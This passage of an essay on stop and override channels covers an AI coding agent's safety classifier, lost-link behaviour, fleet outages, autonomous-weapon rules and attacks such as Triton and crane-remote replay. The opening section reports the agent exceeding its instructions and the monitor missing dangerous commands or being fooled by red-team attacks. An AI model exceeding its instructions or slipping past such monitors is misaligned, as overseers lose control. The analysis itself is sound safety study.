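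*Auto mode*, which Anthropic made the default for most individual and small-team users in August 2026, goes further by letting the classifier block risky commands. The agent then looks for another way to do the task or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking for permission.

Security Management's *The Authority Gap*, which is about the aerospace and defence industry, argues that people can't review each action of agents that work at machine speed and should check the rules instead.

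When the classifier lets a command through, nobody looks at it. In Anthropic's study, this loss of oversight would have mattered little, because the testers caught only six of the 116 dangerous commands that the classifier allowed, while the classifier caught 800 that the testers approved.

The classifier did worse on real mistakes. In an earlier test, it missed about nine (17%) of 52 cases in which the agent had gone beyond its instructions. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. Anthropic concedes that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who reviews every action carefully, and it still recommends personal review for high-stakes changes.

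In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised that a command was dangerous but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, one user asked the agent to clean up a piece of work, and the classifier treated this as permission to overwrite the project's shared history. Users know what they meant better than any classifier does, so asking them is worth the interruption in these cases.

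Using one classifier everywhere is also risky, because a command that fools it might work against every customer, whereas a tired user endangers one project. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested the classifier with artificial attacks, and Anthropic used some of the results to strengthen it. Its miss rate on those attacks fell from 12% to 7%, but an attacker who can make many attempts still has a fair chance of succeeding.

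The best way to divide the work is probably by whether an action can be undone. Bhatia and Neuman propose that the confidence a system needs before it acts should depend mainly on whether the action is reversible. They warn that if a system asks too often, its users learn to approve requests without reading them.

The delivery company could apply this by having its twelve robots ask only at tram lines and busy junctions. If those make up, say, one crossing in thirty, a request would arrive every five minutes on average instead of every ten seconds. The operator would then usually have the 45 seconds a considered decision takes, and there would be time for the screen to show a live picture, the next tram and what will happen if the operator refuses.

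Asking too seldom is also a problem, because an operator who gets one serious request a month may have forgotten how to judge it. The general who commissioned Hawley's work on Patriot described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". The company could fill some of the quiet hours with practice requests, including some that the operator ought to refuse. This would also show how many bad requests the operator catches.

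## What should a machine do when it loses contact with its operators?

A machine can't obey a stop order that never arrives. If the mobile network fails just as an operator presses Stop, the delivery robot receives nothing, just as it would if nobody wanted it to stop. Signatures and quorums don't help, because they only protect orders that reach the robot.

A *keep-alive signal* is a repeated permission whose absence makes the machine stop. Twice a second, for example, the control room might send robot 14 permission to keep moving. Each permission resets a timer on the robot, and the robot brakes if the timer reaches a set limit, the *time-out*. When the operator presses Stop, the terminal sends the stop order and also stops sending permissions. Even if a tunnel or an attacker blocks the order, the robot brakes once the time-out has passed.

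Wired emergency stops commonly run a small current through the button, and pressing the button breaks the circuit. A severed cable breaks it too, so the machine won't run with its stop button disconnected.

A keep-alive signal makes missed stops less likely, but every fault in the link then halts the machine, even when nobody wanted it to stop.

The permissions need signatures and counters, just as orders do. Otherwise, an attacker could block the operator's stop command and replay an old permission to keep the robot moving. Even with signatures and counters, an attacker can delay a genuine permission. If the robot accepts permissions up to three seconds old and its time-out is two seconds, it may keep moving for five seconds after the operator presses Stop.

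A permission that a server sends automatically shows only that the server is running. The operator may have fainted, or an intruder may control the server. The terminal could prompt the operator to press a key every minute, as some trains require the driver to keep operating a pedal. However, people learn to press the key without looking at the screen.

### Stop, continue, go home or hand over

Braking works well for a delivery robot that loses contact on a wide pavement. Other machines may do better to carry on, return to where they started, or hand control to a simpler controller. This is a small program or circuit that does one job, such as steering a car to the kerb.

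| Machine | Stop | Continue | Return home | Simpler controller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factory robot | Usually safe | Dangerous if someone is within reach | The arm may sweep through the place where someone is standing | Keeps the grip on a heavy part while the arm stands still |
| Car | Safe at the kerb, dangerous in a fast lane | Acceptable for a short distance | A long drive through traffic | Pulls over |
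| Small drone | Falls if the motors stop; can hover until the battery runs low | May fly out of reach | Often best, if it knows where it is and the way is clear | Keeps level and descends |
| Aircraft | Impossible in the air | Predictable, if it keeps to the agreed route | May cross other traffic | Lands at a suitable airport |

The choice is easiest for the factory robot, because its designers control the surroundings and stopping work does little harm. A car's best choice changes from one second to the next, so before it loses contact, it has to keep track of where it could pull over.

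For aircraft, predictability matters more than a quick end to the flight. American rules generally require a pilot who loses radio contact in cloud to follow the last route air traffic control assigned, so that controllers can keep other aircraft out of the way. An uncrewed aircraft can follow the same principle if its operators file a lost-link route before take-off.

A simple backup controller is easier to test than the full driving software, but it may depend on the same cameras, battery or steering motor. If the car loses contact because its main power supply has failed, a backup controller that uses the same supply will fail too.

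The designer also has to decide what happens when the link comes back. Requiring a person to release the robot after every brief loss will take up a lot of the operators' time, but a robot that sets off by itself may injure someone who saw it standing still and reached into the wheel. It seems reasonable to let the robot resume by itself after a pause of a few seconds, with a warning light on throughout, and require a signed release after anything longer. If the operator pressed Stop during the outage, the terminal must keep withholding permission when the link returns, because the robot never received the order and will otherwise drive off.

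### How long should the machine wait?

Suppose a machine loses its link 20 times a day, for two seconds on average, and the lengths follow an exponential distribution, in which short outages are common and long ones increasingly rare. The chance that an outage lasts longer than $T$ seconds is $e^{-T/2}$, so a time-out of $T$ causes

$$20 \times e^{-T/2}$$

unwanted stops a day. The table assumes a speed of 15 metres a second, or 54 km/h, and leaves out the braking distance.

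| Time-out | Unwanted stops a day | Distance before the machine reacts | Time spent moving without contact, per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 12 | 15 m | 16 s |
| 2 s | 7.4 | 30 m | 25 s |
| 5 s | 1.6 | 75 m | 37 s |
| 10 s | 0.13 | 150 m | 40 s |

Each 1.4 seconds added to the time limit halves the number of stops and adds 21 metres to the distance the machine travels after losing contact. With a ten-second limit, the machine stops needlessly about once a week.

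Judging by the last column, the long time-out appears to add little risk. Going from one second to ten adds only 24 seconds a day of movement without contact, because most outages end by themselves long before the limit. If emergencies occur at random and the machine runs around the clock, only about one in 3,600 would fall within those extra seconds. The longer time-out also prevents twelve stops a day.

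But emergencies and outages don't always occur independently. A collision can break the antenna, a fire can destroy the nearest radio mast, and an attacker can block the link during an emergency. In such cases the machine travels the full 150 metres. The time-out should therefore depend primarily on how far the machine can safely travel on its own sensors, and only secondarily on the average number of unwanted stops.

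If staying within that distance would cause too many stops, the machine can respond in stages. It could slow to 5 metres a second after one second of silence and stop only after ten. It would then cover about 70 metres instead of 150 if it brakes firmly. It would still make a full stop only about once a week. It would slow down twelve times a day, which might irritate other drivers but wouldn't need an operator.

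The exponential assumption is also optimistic. If one of the 20 daily outages is a tunnel that takes a minute to drive through, a ten-second limit causes about 1.1 stops a day instead of 0.13, most of them inside the tunnel. It would be much better to put a transmitter in the tunnel, or to have the machine wait outside until it has permission for the whole passage, than to lengthen the time-out to a minute.

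### When a whole fleet stops

The calculation treats each machine separately, but a single event can stop many of them at once. According to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025), a power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025 knocked out traffic signals and cellular networks, and Waymo's driverless taxis stalled and blocked traffic. Waymo doesn't seem to have published how many taxis stalled.

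Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, where drivers halt and then take turns, but they occasionally ask "fleet response" staff to confirm that it is safe to go. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals on the Saturday of the San Francisco outage. Their requests came in a concentrated spike, and the slow replies added to congestion on streets that were already overwhelmed, according to a Waymo statement quoted in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025).

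The average workload was probably manageable. If all 7,000 crossings had prompted requests, spread evenly over ten hours, about 12 would have arrived each minute, and six people could have answered them at half a minute each. But if 30 arrive each minute for half an hour, the same six people fall behind by 18 requests a minute, and a car that joins the queue at the end of that half hour waits 45 minutes. A car that gets no reply can't distinguish a busy operator from a dead link, so it waits.

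Some of the stalled robotaxis were blocking others, so staff might have had to free them in a particular order, according to a commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society. That is difficult when remote assistance handles each car separately.

Philip Koopman, a self-driving safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software did not appear to have failed and called the incident an "operational management failure". That fits Waymo's account. The cars stopped and requested guidance when unsure, as designed, but the company could not handle so many requests at once.

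Waymo paused its service and pulled cars off the road, according to eWeek's *Waymo to Update Robotaxi Software After SF Blackout Exposes Navigation Gaps*. Bloomberg's *Waymo to Update Software Across Fleet After Major Power Failure* (2025) reports that the company also promised to improve the software so that its cars handle power cuts better. If the cars ask for fewer confirmations, the queue of requests will be shorter, but the cars will cross more dark junctions without a human check. Missy Cummings, who directs a robotics centre at George Mason University, thinks regulators need to set rules for how companies use remote operation.

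A few months later, on the evening of 31 March 2026, cars from another fleet stopped in the middle of roads across Wuhan, China. They belonged to Apollo Go, the robotaxi service of the technology company Baidu. Police received the first reports at 8:57 p.m., according to Caixin Global (2026). Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026) cites a traffic officer's estimate that at least 100 cars were affected. Some stopped on overpasses and elevated roads, with passengers trapped inside for up to two hours, Gioino (2026) reports in Fortune.

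The police blamed a suspected "system failure" and reported no injuries. They didn't say what had failed, so it is unclear whether the cars had lost contact with Baidu's servers or stopped for some other reason. Either way, a car stopped on an elevated road was not in a safe state. *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (Wang, 2026) reports that videos showed other vehicles had run into the back of some of the robotaxis.

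Little is known about what Baidu's remote staff did. One passenger needed half an hour just to reach a customer representative, according to a journalist's post quoted by ForkLog (2026). Apollo Go workers went out to the cars with the traffic authorities. Rescuing cars in person is slow, since ten crews would need more than three hours to clear 100 cars if each car took a crew 20 minutes, including the journey.

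China then suspended new licences for "level four" vehicles, which need no human driver under set conditions. The suspension halted expansion and new test projects at Baidu's competitors as well, and local governments had to tighten their safety reviews, according to Bloomberg's *China Suspends Autonomous Driving Permits After Baidu Outage* (2026).

A fleet operator could reduce this risk by not having every car respond in the same way at the same time. Cars that lose contact with a shared server could finish the current trip if the road is clear, then park on different streets. The operator also needs enough staff to handle the worst hour, or an arrangement with the city that lets police move a stopped car without waiting for the company.

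### Jamming as an order

A jammer drowns out a radio link with noise. It needs no cryptographic key, and it can't make a machine accept a false message. But if the machine has a fixed response to losing contact, anyone who can jam the link can trigger that response. The designer should therefore choose the response on the assumption that an enemy will sometimes decide when it happens.

If a robot stops whenever it loses its keep-alive signal, the case for authenticating stop orders is weaker, because pranksters who can't forge a stop order can jam the signal instead. Jamming does much the same harm as forged stops, but one forged message can stop a robot until somebody releases it, whereas a jammer has to keep transmitting. That makes the jammer easier to locate, and the robot may be able to resume when the jamming ends. Jamming also affects only the area the transmitter can cover.

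If a drone returns home when it loses contact, an attacker can end its mission early by jamming the link, and anyone who watches where it goes may find its operators. If the jammer also blocks satellite navigation, the drone may not find its way home, so it needs a further fallback, such as a controlled landing. If a vehicle instead switches to a simpler controller, an attacker can force the switch by jamming, which disables pedestrian detection if the simpler controller can't recognise pedestrians.

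If a machine distinguishes jamming from an ordinary loss of coverage and continues operating when it detects jamming, an attacker could again jam the link to block a genuine stop command.

A second link over a different network helps more. In the earlier example, the link is down for 40 seconds a day in total. Two such links that failed independently would both be down for only about one second every two months. But one event can easily affect several networks, as the San Francisco power cut showed, and a jammer could also block both links at once.

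### Weapons that lose their link

If a weapon stops whenever it loses contact, an enemy can stop it by jamming its signal. Armed forces have responded with weapons that can keep operating without contact. In June 2025, Ukraine attacked airfields deep inside Russia with drones that could adjust their flight after losing the pilot's signal, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*. The pilots had chosen the targets in that attack, whereas Russia's V2U, which Ukrainian intelligence described as autonomous, can reportedly find, select and attack targets without any operator.

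Continuing towards a target that a person has chosen is very different from choosing a new one. The US Defense Department made this distinction in 2012, in the first version of Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomous weapons. The rule applied to uncrewed platforms carrying semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets an operator has selected. If communications degraded or failed, such a weapon could still attack a target that an authorised person had already selected, but it was not to select and attack other targets by itself.

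The Department of Defense's 2023 revision, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, no longer contains this rule but has a more general one. A weapon must complete an attack within the time, area and other limits that its commanders and operators intended. If it can't, it must break off or get further input from an operator before continuing. Without a link it can't get that input, so a weapon that can't stay within its limits must break off. Losing contact doesn't trigger the rule by itself, so a weapon that remains within its limits may continue.

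The omission may matter less than it appears, because a semi-autonomous weapon is still defined as one that attacks only what an operator has selected. A drone designed to start choosing its own targets when jammed would count as autonomous, and would generally need approval from three senior officials before development and again before entering service. But the directive exempts some defensive weapons from this review, and the deputy secretary of defense can waive it for "urgent military need". Under the old rule, engineers could also test for a specific behaviour, which is easier than checking whether a weapon has stayed within its commander's intentions.

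Human Rights Watch (2023) noted with concern that the same revision removed a phrase in one of the directive's main requirements about losing control of a weapon to unauthorised parties. An official said the change was made for technical accuracy, and other parts of the text still require protection against interference by such parties. The directive lists jamming as a possible cause of failure, but adds that minimising failure does not mean "never engaging targets".

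In March 2026, the Congressional Research Service still listed the January 2023 version of the directive as the latest. The White House has since ordered the Pentagon to review and update the directive within 90 days. That update was pending in July, so the wording described here may be out of date.

One question for any new version of the directive is how long a person's choice of target remains valid. An article in Just Security describes a hypothetical swarm of drones sent to attack a formation of tanks that a reconnaissance aircraft saw 20 minutes earlier. When the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered, and the directive doesn't make clear whether the drones may hunt for them one by one. At 30 km/h, a tank could be anywhere within ten kilometres of where it was seen, an area of more than 300 square kilometres that may contain other vehicles.

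The targeting order could expire after a set time, as a signed release does, and apply only within a set area. A drone that found no target within those limits would break off unless an operator renewed the order. Jamming would prevent renewal, so it would protect any tanks that had scattered.

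## How have attackers used safety and remote-control systems as a way in?

A jammer can trigger only the response that the machine's designer chose in advance. An attacker who gets into the override channel can do more, because the machine gives that channel priority over its normal controls. An emergency stop overrides the operator's commands, and a manufacturer's service link can often be used to replace the machine's software.

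Override channels also sit idle most of the time. Purdue cyberTAP, a university cybersecurity programme, explains that industrial safety systems play no part in a plant's daily work but must always be ready. Operators will probably notice within minutes if an intruder breaks a pump's normal controls, but they may not notice that its emergency shutdown has been disabled until there is an emergency.

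Safety and remote-control channels often stay open when all other access to a machine is locked. A stop control has to work for someone who has forgotten a password, and the manufacturer's engineers need a way in when the main software has crashed.

### Triton: an attack on a plant's safety controllers

In 2017, intruders reached the safety controllers of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. E&E News reconstructed the case in 2019 from interviews and non-public documents, and identified the plant as Petro Rabigh on the Red Sea. However, Jeffries, Saravia and colleagues (2022) caution in *Cyber Risk to Mission Case Study*, written for the American research organisation MITRE, that nobody has identified the victim with confidence.

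Such a plant has two layers of computers. The control system keeps temperatures, pressures and flows where the operators want them. The safety system, here Triconex controllers made by the French company Schneider Electric, monitors for dangerous conditions and shuts the process down when it detects them. This automatic veto over the control system doesn't require a person's approval. The controllers at this plant monitored burners and sulphur recovery, where a malfunction could have caused explosions and released toxic gas, according to Dark Reading's *Indictment of Russian National Offers Glimpse Into Methodical Targeting of Energy Firm*.

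Suppose the control system lets the process become dangerous once in ten years, and the safety system fails one time in a thousand when needed. If the two fail independently, an accident happens about once in 10,000 years. But an intruder who controls both systems can create the danger and disable the protection at the same time. Engineers call this a *common-cause failure*, one event that defeats several safeguards thought to be independent.

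The intruders moved from the office network to the plant's control network and then to the safety controllers, according to the FBI's *TRITON Malware Remains Threat to Global Critical Infrastructure Industrial Control Systems (ICS)* (2022). The separation between networks should have stopped them, but an engineering workstation on the control network was also connected to the safety controllers. The intruders reached that workstation with stolen login details, through a server that stored the plant's operating data. A physical key should also have stopped them. The controllers accept new code only when a key switch is set to "program", but staff had left some of the switches in that position. Jeffries and colleagues blame the owner for both failures.

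The plant shut down twice, apparently without the intruders intending it. In June, a safety controller stopped part of the plant for no obvious reason. Schneider Electric's specialists examined the controller in their laboratory and found nothing very unusual, so the plant restarted. On the evening of 4 August, two emergency shutdown systems stopped part of the complex while the control room's screens showed nothing wrong. This time investigators found malicious software, later named Triton, which had altered at least six controllers. The software contained bugs, and when several controllers detected an anomaly, they put the plant into a safe state. The plant stayed down for more than a week.

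The controllers protected the plant by stopping when they had an internal fault, but a version of Triton without the bugs might not have triggered that response. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Four Russian Government Employees Charged in Two Historical Hacking Campaigns*, the intruders designed Triton to make the safety system behave unsafely while appearing to run normally.

Tripwire reports that FireEye, the security company the plant hired, reasoned that the intruders already had access to the control system and could have shut the plant down from there. FireEye concluded that they went on to the safety controllers to cause as much damage as possible. E&E News's sources thought the intruders meant to keep their access and wait for the right moment, which is compatible with FireEye's conclusion.

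Public attributions to Russia became firmer over time. In October 2018, FireEye linked the intrusion with "high confidence" to TsNIIKhM, a state research institute in Moscow, but acknowledged that it had no specific evidence that the institute had built Triton. In October 2020, the US Treasury sanctioned the institute, which it held responsible for building Triton. In March 2022, the Justice Department unsealed an indictment of Evgeny Gladkikh, a programmer at the institute, though an indictment only alleges guilt. A week later, the Treasury sanctioned Gladkikh and two of the institute's leaders (US Treasury, *Treasury Targets Sanctions Evasion Networks and Russian Technology Companies Enabling Putin's War*, 2022).

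The official accounts don't establish how the intruders first got in. The Treasury mentions phishing (deceptive messages), and the indictment gives no explanation. E&E News mentions a badly configured firewall.

Miller, Brubaker and colleagues report in *TRITON Actor TTP Profile, Custom Attack Tools, Detections, and ATT&CK Mapping* that FireEye found the same intruders at a second facility. The indictment also describes a failed attempt in 2018 to break into an American company that ran similar refineries. Schneider Electric released a corrected version of the controller in June 2018, but the FBI warned almost four years later that older, vulnerable versions were still in use.

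### Radio remotes for cranes

Triton took a skilled team months, but at about the same time, strangers with modest equipment could have taken over many construction cranes. In *A Security Analysis of Radio Remote Controllers for Industrial Applications* (2019), Andersson, Balduzzi and colleagues at the security company Trend Micro examined the handheld remotes that operators use to drive cranes, hoists and mining machines. They tested remotes from seven manufacturers, and all seven systems accepted a recorded command as if it were new, which left them less well protected than most garage-door openers.

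The researchers also tested working machines, with the owners' permission. They could switch each one back on after its operator had pressed the emergency stop. The start command was a radio message with no more protection than a command to move left, so an attacker could forge it and restart the machine while someone stood under the load. An attacker could also repeat the stop command indefinitely to keep the machine out of use.

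Some of the remotes had a passcode, but it locked only the handset. The receiver on the crane couldn't detect whether the sender had entered a passcode, so an attacker with a different transmitter didn't need one. The manufacturers had designed such features to prevent accidents, for example by stopping an untrained worker from using a remote, and the features probably do that well.

Several manufacturers have since corrected their products, and at least one of them had never issued a software fix before. TrendAI's *Attacks Against Industrial Machines via Vulnerable Radio Remote Controllers* reports that in October 2020 American authorities published another warning about remotes covered by the research, and that the manufacturer released new software. Some manufacturers were also moving to standard protocols such as Bluetooth Low Energy.

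These fixes reach working machines slowly. To update a receiver, a technician usually has to climb to the top of the machine and open a box. The researchers found remotes in service for more than 15 years, and a factory crane whose radio nobody had touched since 2012. At that rate, some remotes sold in 2018 will still be working in 2033. Owners are probably more reluctant to stop work than to pay for a new remote, since a remote costs at most about $2,000 and a large indoor crane costs several hundred thousand.

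Andersson and colleagues suggested connecting future remotes to a network so that manufacturers could update them from a distance, although this would also expose the remotes to more attackers. Many electric buses already have such a connection.

### What Ruter found in the Yutong bus

In 2025 Ruter, the public transport operator for Oslo and Akershus in Norway, tested two electric buses inside a mountain that blocks radio signals. A three-year-old bus from the Dutch manufacturer VDL could receive new software only through a physical connection, according to Møller's *Oslo transit authority tests cyber risks in Chinese electric buses*. The other, a new bus from the Chinese manufacturer Yutong, had a mobile-network link for updates and diagnostics.

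Ruter's *We have conducted a comprehensive safety test of electric buses* reports that this link gave Yutong access to the control system for the bus's battery and power supply. Ruter concluded that "in theory" the manufacturer could stop the bus or make it unusable. It found no sign that anyone had misused the access, and the bus's cameras had no internet connection. A wire story in Newsday made a stronger claim about the buses, that the test showed Yutong "could remotely turn them off". Ruter did not report shutting down a bus through the link.

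*Yutong rejects remote control claims over electric buses in Norway* (electrive, 2025) reports that Yutong called remote control of its buses from China technically impossible. Yutong said the bus's data unit has no physical connection to the steering, propulsion or brakes, and that updates need the bus operator's explicit approval and affect only comfort, display and diagnostic functions.

This doesn't fully answer Ruter. Even if nobody can reach a bus's brakes and steering remotely, the bus will still stop if someone cuts its power, and the two companies disagree about whether the link reaches anything that could do this. The promise to ask for approval gives the operator a real veto only if the bus itself refuses unapproved updates. If the check runs on Yutong's server, anyone who controls the server can skip it.

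That person does not have to work for Yutong. Experts found weaknesses in a Chinese update platform whose customers include Yutong, and the provider has since fixed them. A manufacturer may also have its own reasons to immobilise a vehicle, as people suspected when Polish trains would not run after a competitor had serviced them.

Sustainable Bus' *Yutong responds to cybersecurity allegations* argues that the risk comes from remote updating, which a new Mercedes bus also has, rather than from the country of origin. A Danish review found no documented security gap specific to China, according to EconoTimes' *Yutong Overseas Bus Sales Rise 22.49% as Buyers Review Security* (2026). Both seem right about the technology, but the country of origin could still matter because a government may be able to order a company to use its access to the buses.

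A later demonstration on a car leaves the same uncertainty. For an Australian television documentary, security researchers simulated a manufacturer's access to a BYD Shark 6 to show how someone could abuse that access. Fortify Labs' *BYD Shark 6* (2026) explains that they assumed the access and did not investigate how an outsider might obtain it. BYD replied that the "hacker" had tapped into the vehicle's wiring, according to Carscoops' *BYD Says ‘Hacker’ Tapped Into Shark 6 Wiring As Aussie Documentary Slammed* (2026).

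### Which defences would have worked?

*Separate hardware and credentials* help only if nothing connects the two sides. The Saudi plant had separate safety controllers, but one workstation connected them to other systems. The FBI recommends an isolated safety network whose workstations never connect to any other network. Where other systems need data from it, a *one-way gateway* can let data out but nothing in. With these measures in place, passwords stolen from the office network would probably have been useless against the controllers. On the Yutong bus, separate credentials for reading diagnostics and for changing the power system would let Ruter allow only the first.

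Jeffries and colleagues also recommend protection that doesn't depend on software, such as relay circuits and pressure-relief valves, which an intruder can't reprogram remotely.

A *stop-only channel* would have limited the danger at the plant. The safety controllers were there to stop the process, but they also accepted new programs, which the intruders exploited. A simple stop circuit can't be reprogrammed to ignore a dangerous pressure. A crane could also have a stop-only transmitter, with a restart that requires somebody at the machine. An attacker who forged its signal could then halt the crane but not make it drop a load.

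A stop-only link would do little to protect the buses, because Ruter fears a remote stop itself. One bus parked at a kerb does little harm, but hundreds stopping at once could paralyse a city. The operator could instead require its own approval for any remote stop, or limit the number of buses that one command can affect.

Requiring someone to turn a physical key before a controller can be reprogrammed has the best evidence in its favour. By E&E News's account, the intruders could overwrite only the controllers left in program mode, so the key did protect the others. A US advisory reproduced by GCVE also lists the key position as a condition for the attack. The protection failed where people had left the key in program mode, which saves a walk to the controller. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security advised owners to remove the key, lock it away and show an alarm whenever a controller is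 in program mode. The alarm should appear on a display outside the control system, where an intruder can't suppress it.

One manufacturer of crane remotes designed its receivers to accept a new remote without anyone touching the receiver, because receivers usually sit out of reach. If the owner had enabled this feature, a stranger could have used it to replace the operator's remote with another.

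Requiring a technician to visit each bus also delays repairs. Movia, Denmark's largest public transport company, had 262 Yutong buses in 2025. At half an hour per bus, updating them by hand would take 131 hours, and any security flaw would remain on a bus until a technician reached it. A reasonable compromise might be for depot staff to turn a key on each bus so that it accepts a signed update that night.

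*Local disconnection* suits the Yutong bus because outside signals can reach its critical systems by only one route. Ruter is adding firewalls under its own control and a delay that lets staff inspect updates before they reach the bus. Inspection works only if staff can read the update and judge what it does, which is hard for a large program. Ruter expects the next generation of buses to be more integrated and harder to isolate.

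Cutting the link does nothing about harmful code already inside the system. At the Saudi plant, investigators feared that the intruders had left programs that would activate when the connection was lost. It is therefore worth finding out how a machine behaves without its link before an attack forces operators to cut it.

*Logs that the controlled machine can't alter* might have exposed Triton two months earlier. In June, the specialists had only the controller to examine, and it seemed healthy. A separate record of every program loaded and every turn of the key would have given them entries to investigate. In mid-August, as the first investigation began, the intruders deleted traces of Triton from the plant's workstations. They couldn't have deleted them from a log on equipment that accepts new entries but no changes.

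The cranes kept no useful records, and after an incident their owners just replaced parts. Investigators would need logs from both the crane and the handset, because a replayed order looks genuine in the crane's log. By comparing the two, they could spot an order the handset never sent.

### More equipment to protect

The Saudi plant's data server, installed to keep records, gave the intruders a path to the workstation. Every extra network, gateway or log costs money, needs updates and gives attackers something else to break into, which is a reason not to add equipment too freely.

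The seriousness of this objection depends on what the extra channel can do. Suppose the channels are independent, and each has a 2% chance of being captured in a year and a 1% chance of failing when someone needs to stop the machine.

| Design | Stop fails when needed | Attacker can forge a stop | Attacker can forge a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| One full channel | 1% | 2% | 2% |
| Two full channels | 0.01% | 4% | 4% |
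| One full and one stop-only | 0.01% | 4% | 2% |

Adding a second full channel makes missed stops much rarer but doubles the chance of a forged release. If the second channel can only send stop commands, missed stops become just as rare and the chance of a forged release doesn't rise, although the chance of a forged stop still doubles.

A forged stop at a refinery can be expensive. Petro Rabigh sold more than $9 billion of products a year, so shutting the whole complex for a week would delay or lose about $170 million in sales. If every capture led to such a shutdown, the second channel would add about $3.3 million a year in expected losses. With one emergency every ten years, the channel would pay for itself only if a missed stop cost more than about $3.4 billion.

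If a stop button wired directly to the equipment, inside a guarded control room, has a 0.1% chance of capture a year instead of 2%, the expected loss falls to about $170,000. The button is then worthwhile once a missed stop would cost about $170 million, which a major explosion could easily do. Keeping a second stop channel off the network may therefore matter more than any credential.

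## Why do test missiles carry a remote destruct command and armed nuclear missiles none?

A rocket can't brake, so the usual way to stop one that has gone off course is to destroy it. On American test ranges, a *range safety officer* tracks the rocket and sends a destruct command by radio if it threatens people. Small explosive charges then split the motor casing, and the rocket loses thrust and falls.

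In October 1992, Air Force officials destroyed an unarmed Minuteman I that had begun to corkscrew, two minutes after it took off from the California coast, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Errant Test Missile Destroyed in Air*. On the first test flight of the Pershing II, an officer pressed the destruct button, although the missile was already breaking up, according to Time's *missile misfire*.

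A remote destruct command is easy to justify on a test missile. A forged command would destroy one unarmed missile, but if a needed command failed, a 33-tonne Minuteman could fall on a town. American nuclear missiles on duty have no such command, so nobody can call one back after it leaves its silo or submarine.

### Moving the decision on board

In 2017, SpaceX began flying its Falcon 9 rockets with an *autonomous flight safety system*, and other launch companies have since adopted such systems. Before each flight, engineers load rules into computers on the rocket, such as lines on a map that the rocket's predicted point of impact may not cross. The computers work out the rocket's position from satellite navigation and motion sensors, and end the flight if the rocket breaks a rule.

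This removes the radio link for the destruct command, so nobody can forge or jam it. It also saves time, since a rocket moving at three kilometres a second travels 15 kilometres in the five seconds a person takes to react. And a fault on the ground can no longer end the flight of a working rocket. In May 2017, safety officials had to terminate the first flight of Rocket Lab's Electron because a contractor had misconfigured the ground equipment that received the rocket's data. Nothing was wrong with the rocket itself.

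The range no longer has a person who can recognise when a reading makes no sense. The engineers have to foresee every dangerous situation, and a wrong boundary or a shared sensor fault could get a healthy rocket destroyed or let a dangerous one keep flying.

An autonomous destruct system wouldn't stop a nuclear missile launched without permission, because the missile may fly perfectly and no sensor on board can detect whether the president approved the launch. That information has to come from outside, which requires a radio link and brings the problems of protecting it.

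### The case for having no destruct command

The Strategic Air Command (SAC) refused to put destruct commands on its operational missiles because it feared the Soviets might find a way to detonate them all in flight. *Disabling a Nuclear Weapon in Midflight* (Allen and Levin, 2024) takes this account from Eric Schlosser's book *Command and Control*. In wartime, a forged destruct command could remove the threat of retaliation meant to deter an attack. An enemy who merely believed it had the codes might be more willing to strike first.

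If an armed missile has no remote destruct channel, nobody can steal the codes to it. This argument is unusually strong for missiles because foreign intelligence services would have decades to try to capture the channel.

Allen and Levin also quote General Thomas Power, an early head of SAC, as warning that such a mechanism "would create a fail-disable potential for knowledge agents to 'dud'" the weapon. By "knowledge agents", Power presumably meant spies or insiders who knew how it worked. The quotation comes from Schlosser, but the words "recall or self-destruct mechanism" are Allen and Levin's own. The National Security Archive's *New History of Nuclear Weapons Control (and Lack Thereof)* (2013) reproduces a sample of the documents behind Schlosser's book, which includes no message from Power on this subject. Power may have been objecting to something else, such as coded launch locks,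 which SAC also resisted and which could "dud" a missile just as well.

SAC's tolerance for that kind of risk changed. In 1977 it made its Minuteman crews depend on unlock codes from outside so that one of the two officers could sleep on duty and SAC could manage with fewer crews (Blair 2015, drawing on SAC's own history).

Bombers never posed the same problem because, unlike ballistic missiles, they could turn back. Time's *The Safety Catch On the Deterrent* describes crews who flew towards a "Fail Safe" point without knowing whether the alert was a test. They turned back there unless headquarters ordered them to go on, so silence meant no attack.

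### How Frankel's destruct link would work

The most detailed reply to SAC came from Sherman Frankel, a physicist at the University of Pennsylvania. *Aborting Unauthorized Launches of Nuclear-armed Ballistic Missiles through Postlaunch Destruction* (Frankel, 1990) starts from a 1971 treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union. Each country agreed that if one of its nuclear weapons was involved in an accident, it would "immediately make every effort" to render the weapon harmless or destroy it. Frankel searched the archives of the Air Force and several contractors and found no official study of how to do this after a launch. Although the treaty requires only an effort and not a working device, it is odd that nobody seems to have studied one.

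Frankel proposes "destructive action links", named after the permissive action links that lock a weapon before launch. For these to work, a country has to detect every launch of its own missiles. Sensors near the silos could do this, as could the early-warning satellites that watch for the heat of foreign missiles. Radar on other ships could help detect launches from submarines. Cruise missiles give off too little heat, so each would carry a small transmitter to signal its launch, after a delay long enough to avoid revealing where it came from. The transmitter looks weak against a rogue crew, who could try to disable it before launch.

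Only someone entitled to order a launch can say that a particular launch was unauthorised, so in the United States the decision to destroy would belong to the president. Frankel adds two rules:

- At any level of command that may not decide on a launch, different people must handle launching and destroying.
- If the authority to launch passes legally to a lower level, the authority to destroy passes with it.

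The second rule keeps the system usable after an attack on Washington, but it relies on a commander who has launched by mistake to correct the mistake. The link would let a president reverse a decision to launch, but it gives nobody a veto over a reckless president.

The order would travel by satellite, because a missile soon passes below the horizon. Two or three satellites in high orbit would cover most flight paths, and Frankel calculates that one transmitter would need at most 12 watts. His calculation allows ten minutes to send codes for 50 missiles, or 12 seconds per missile to send its code six times.

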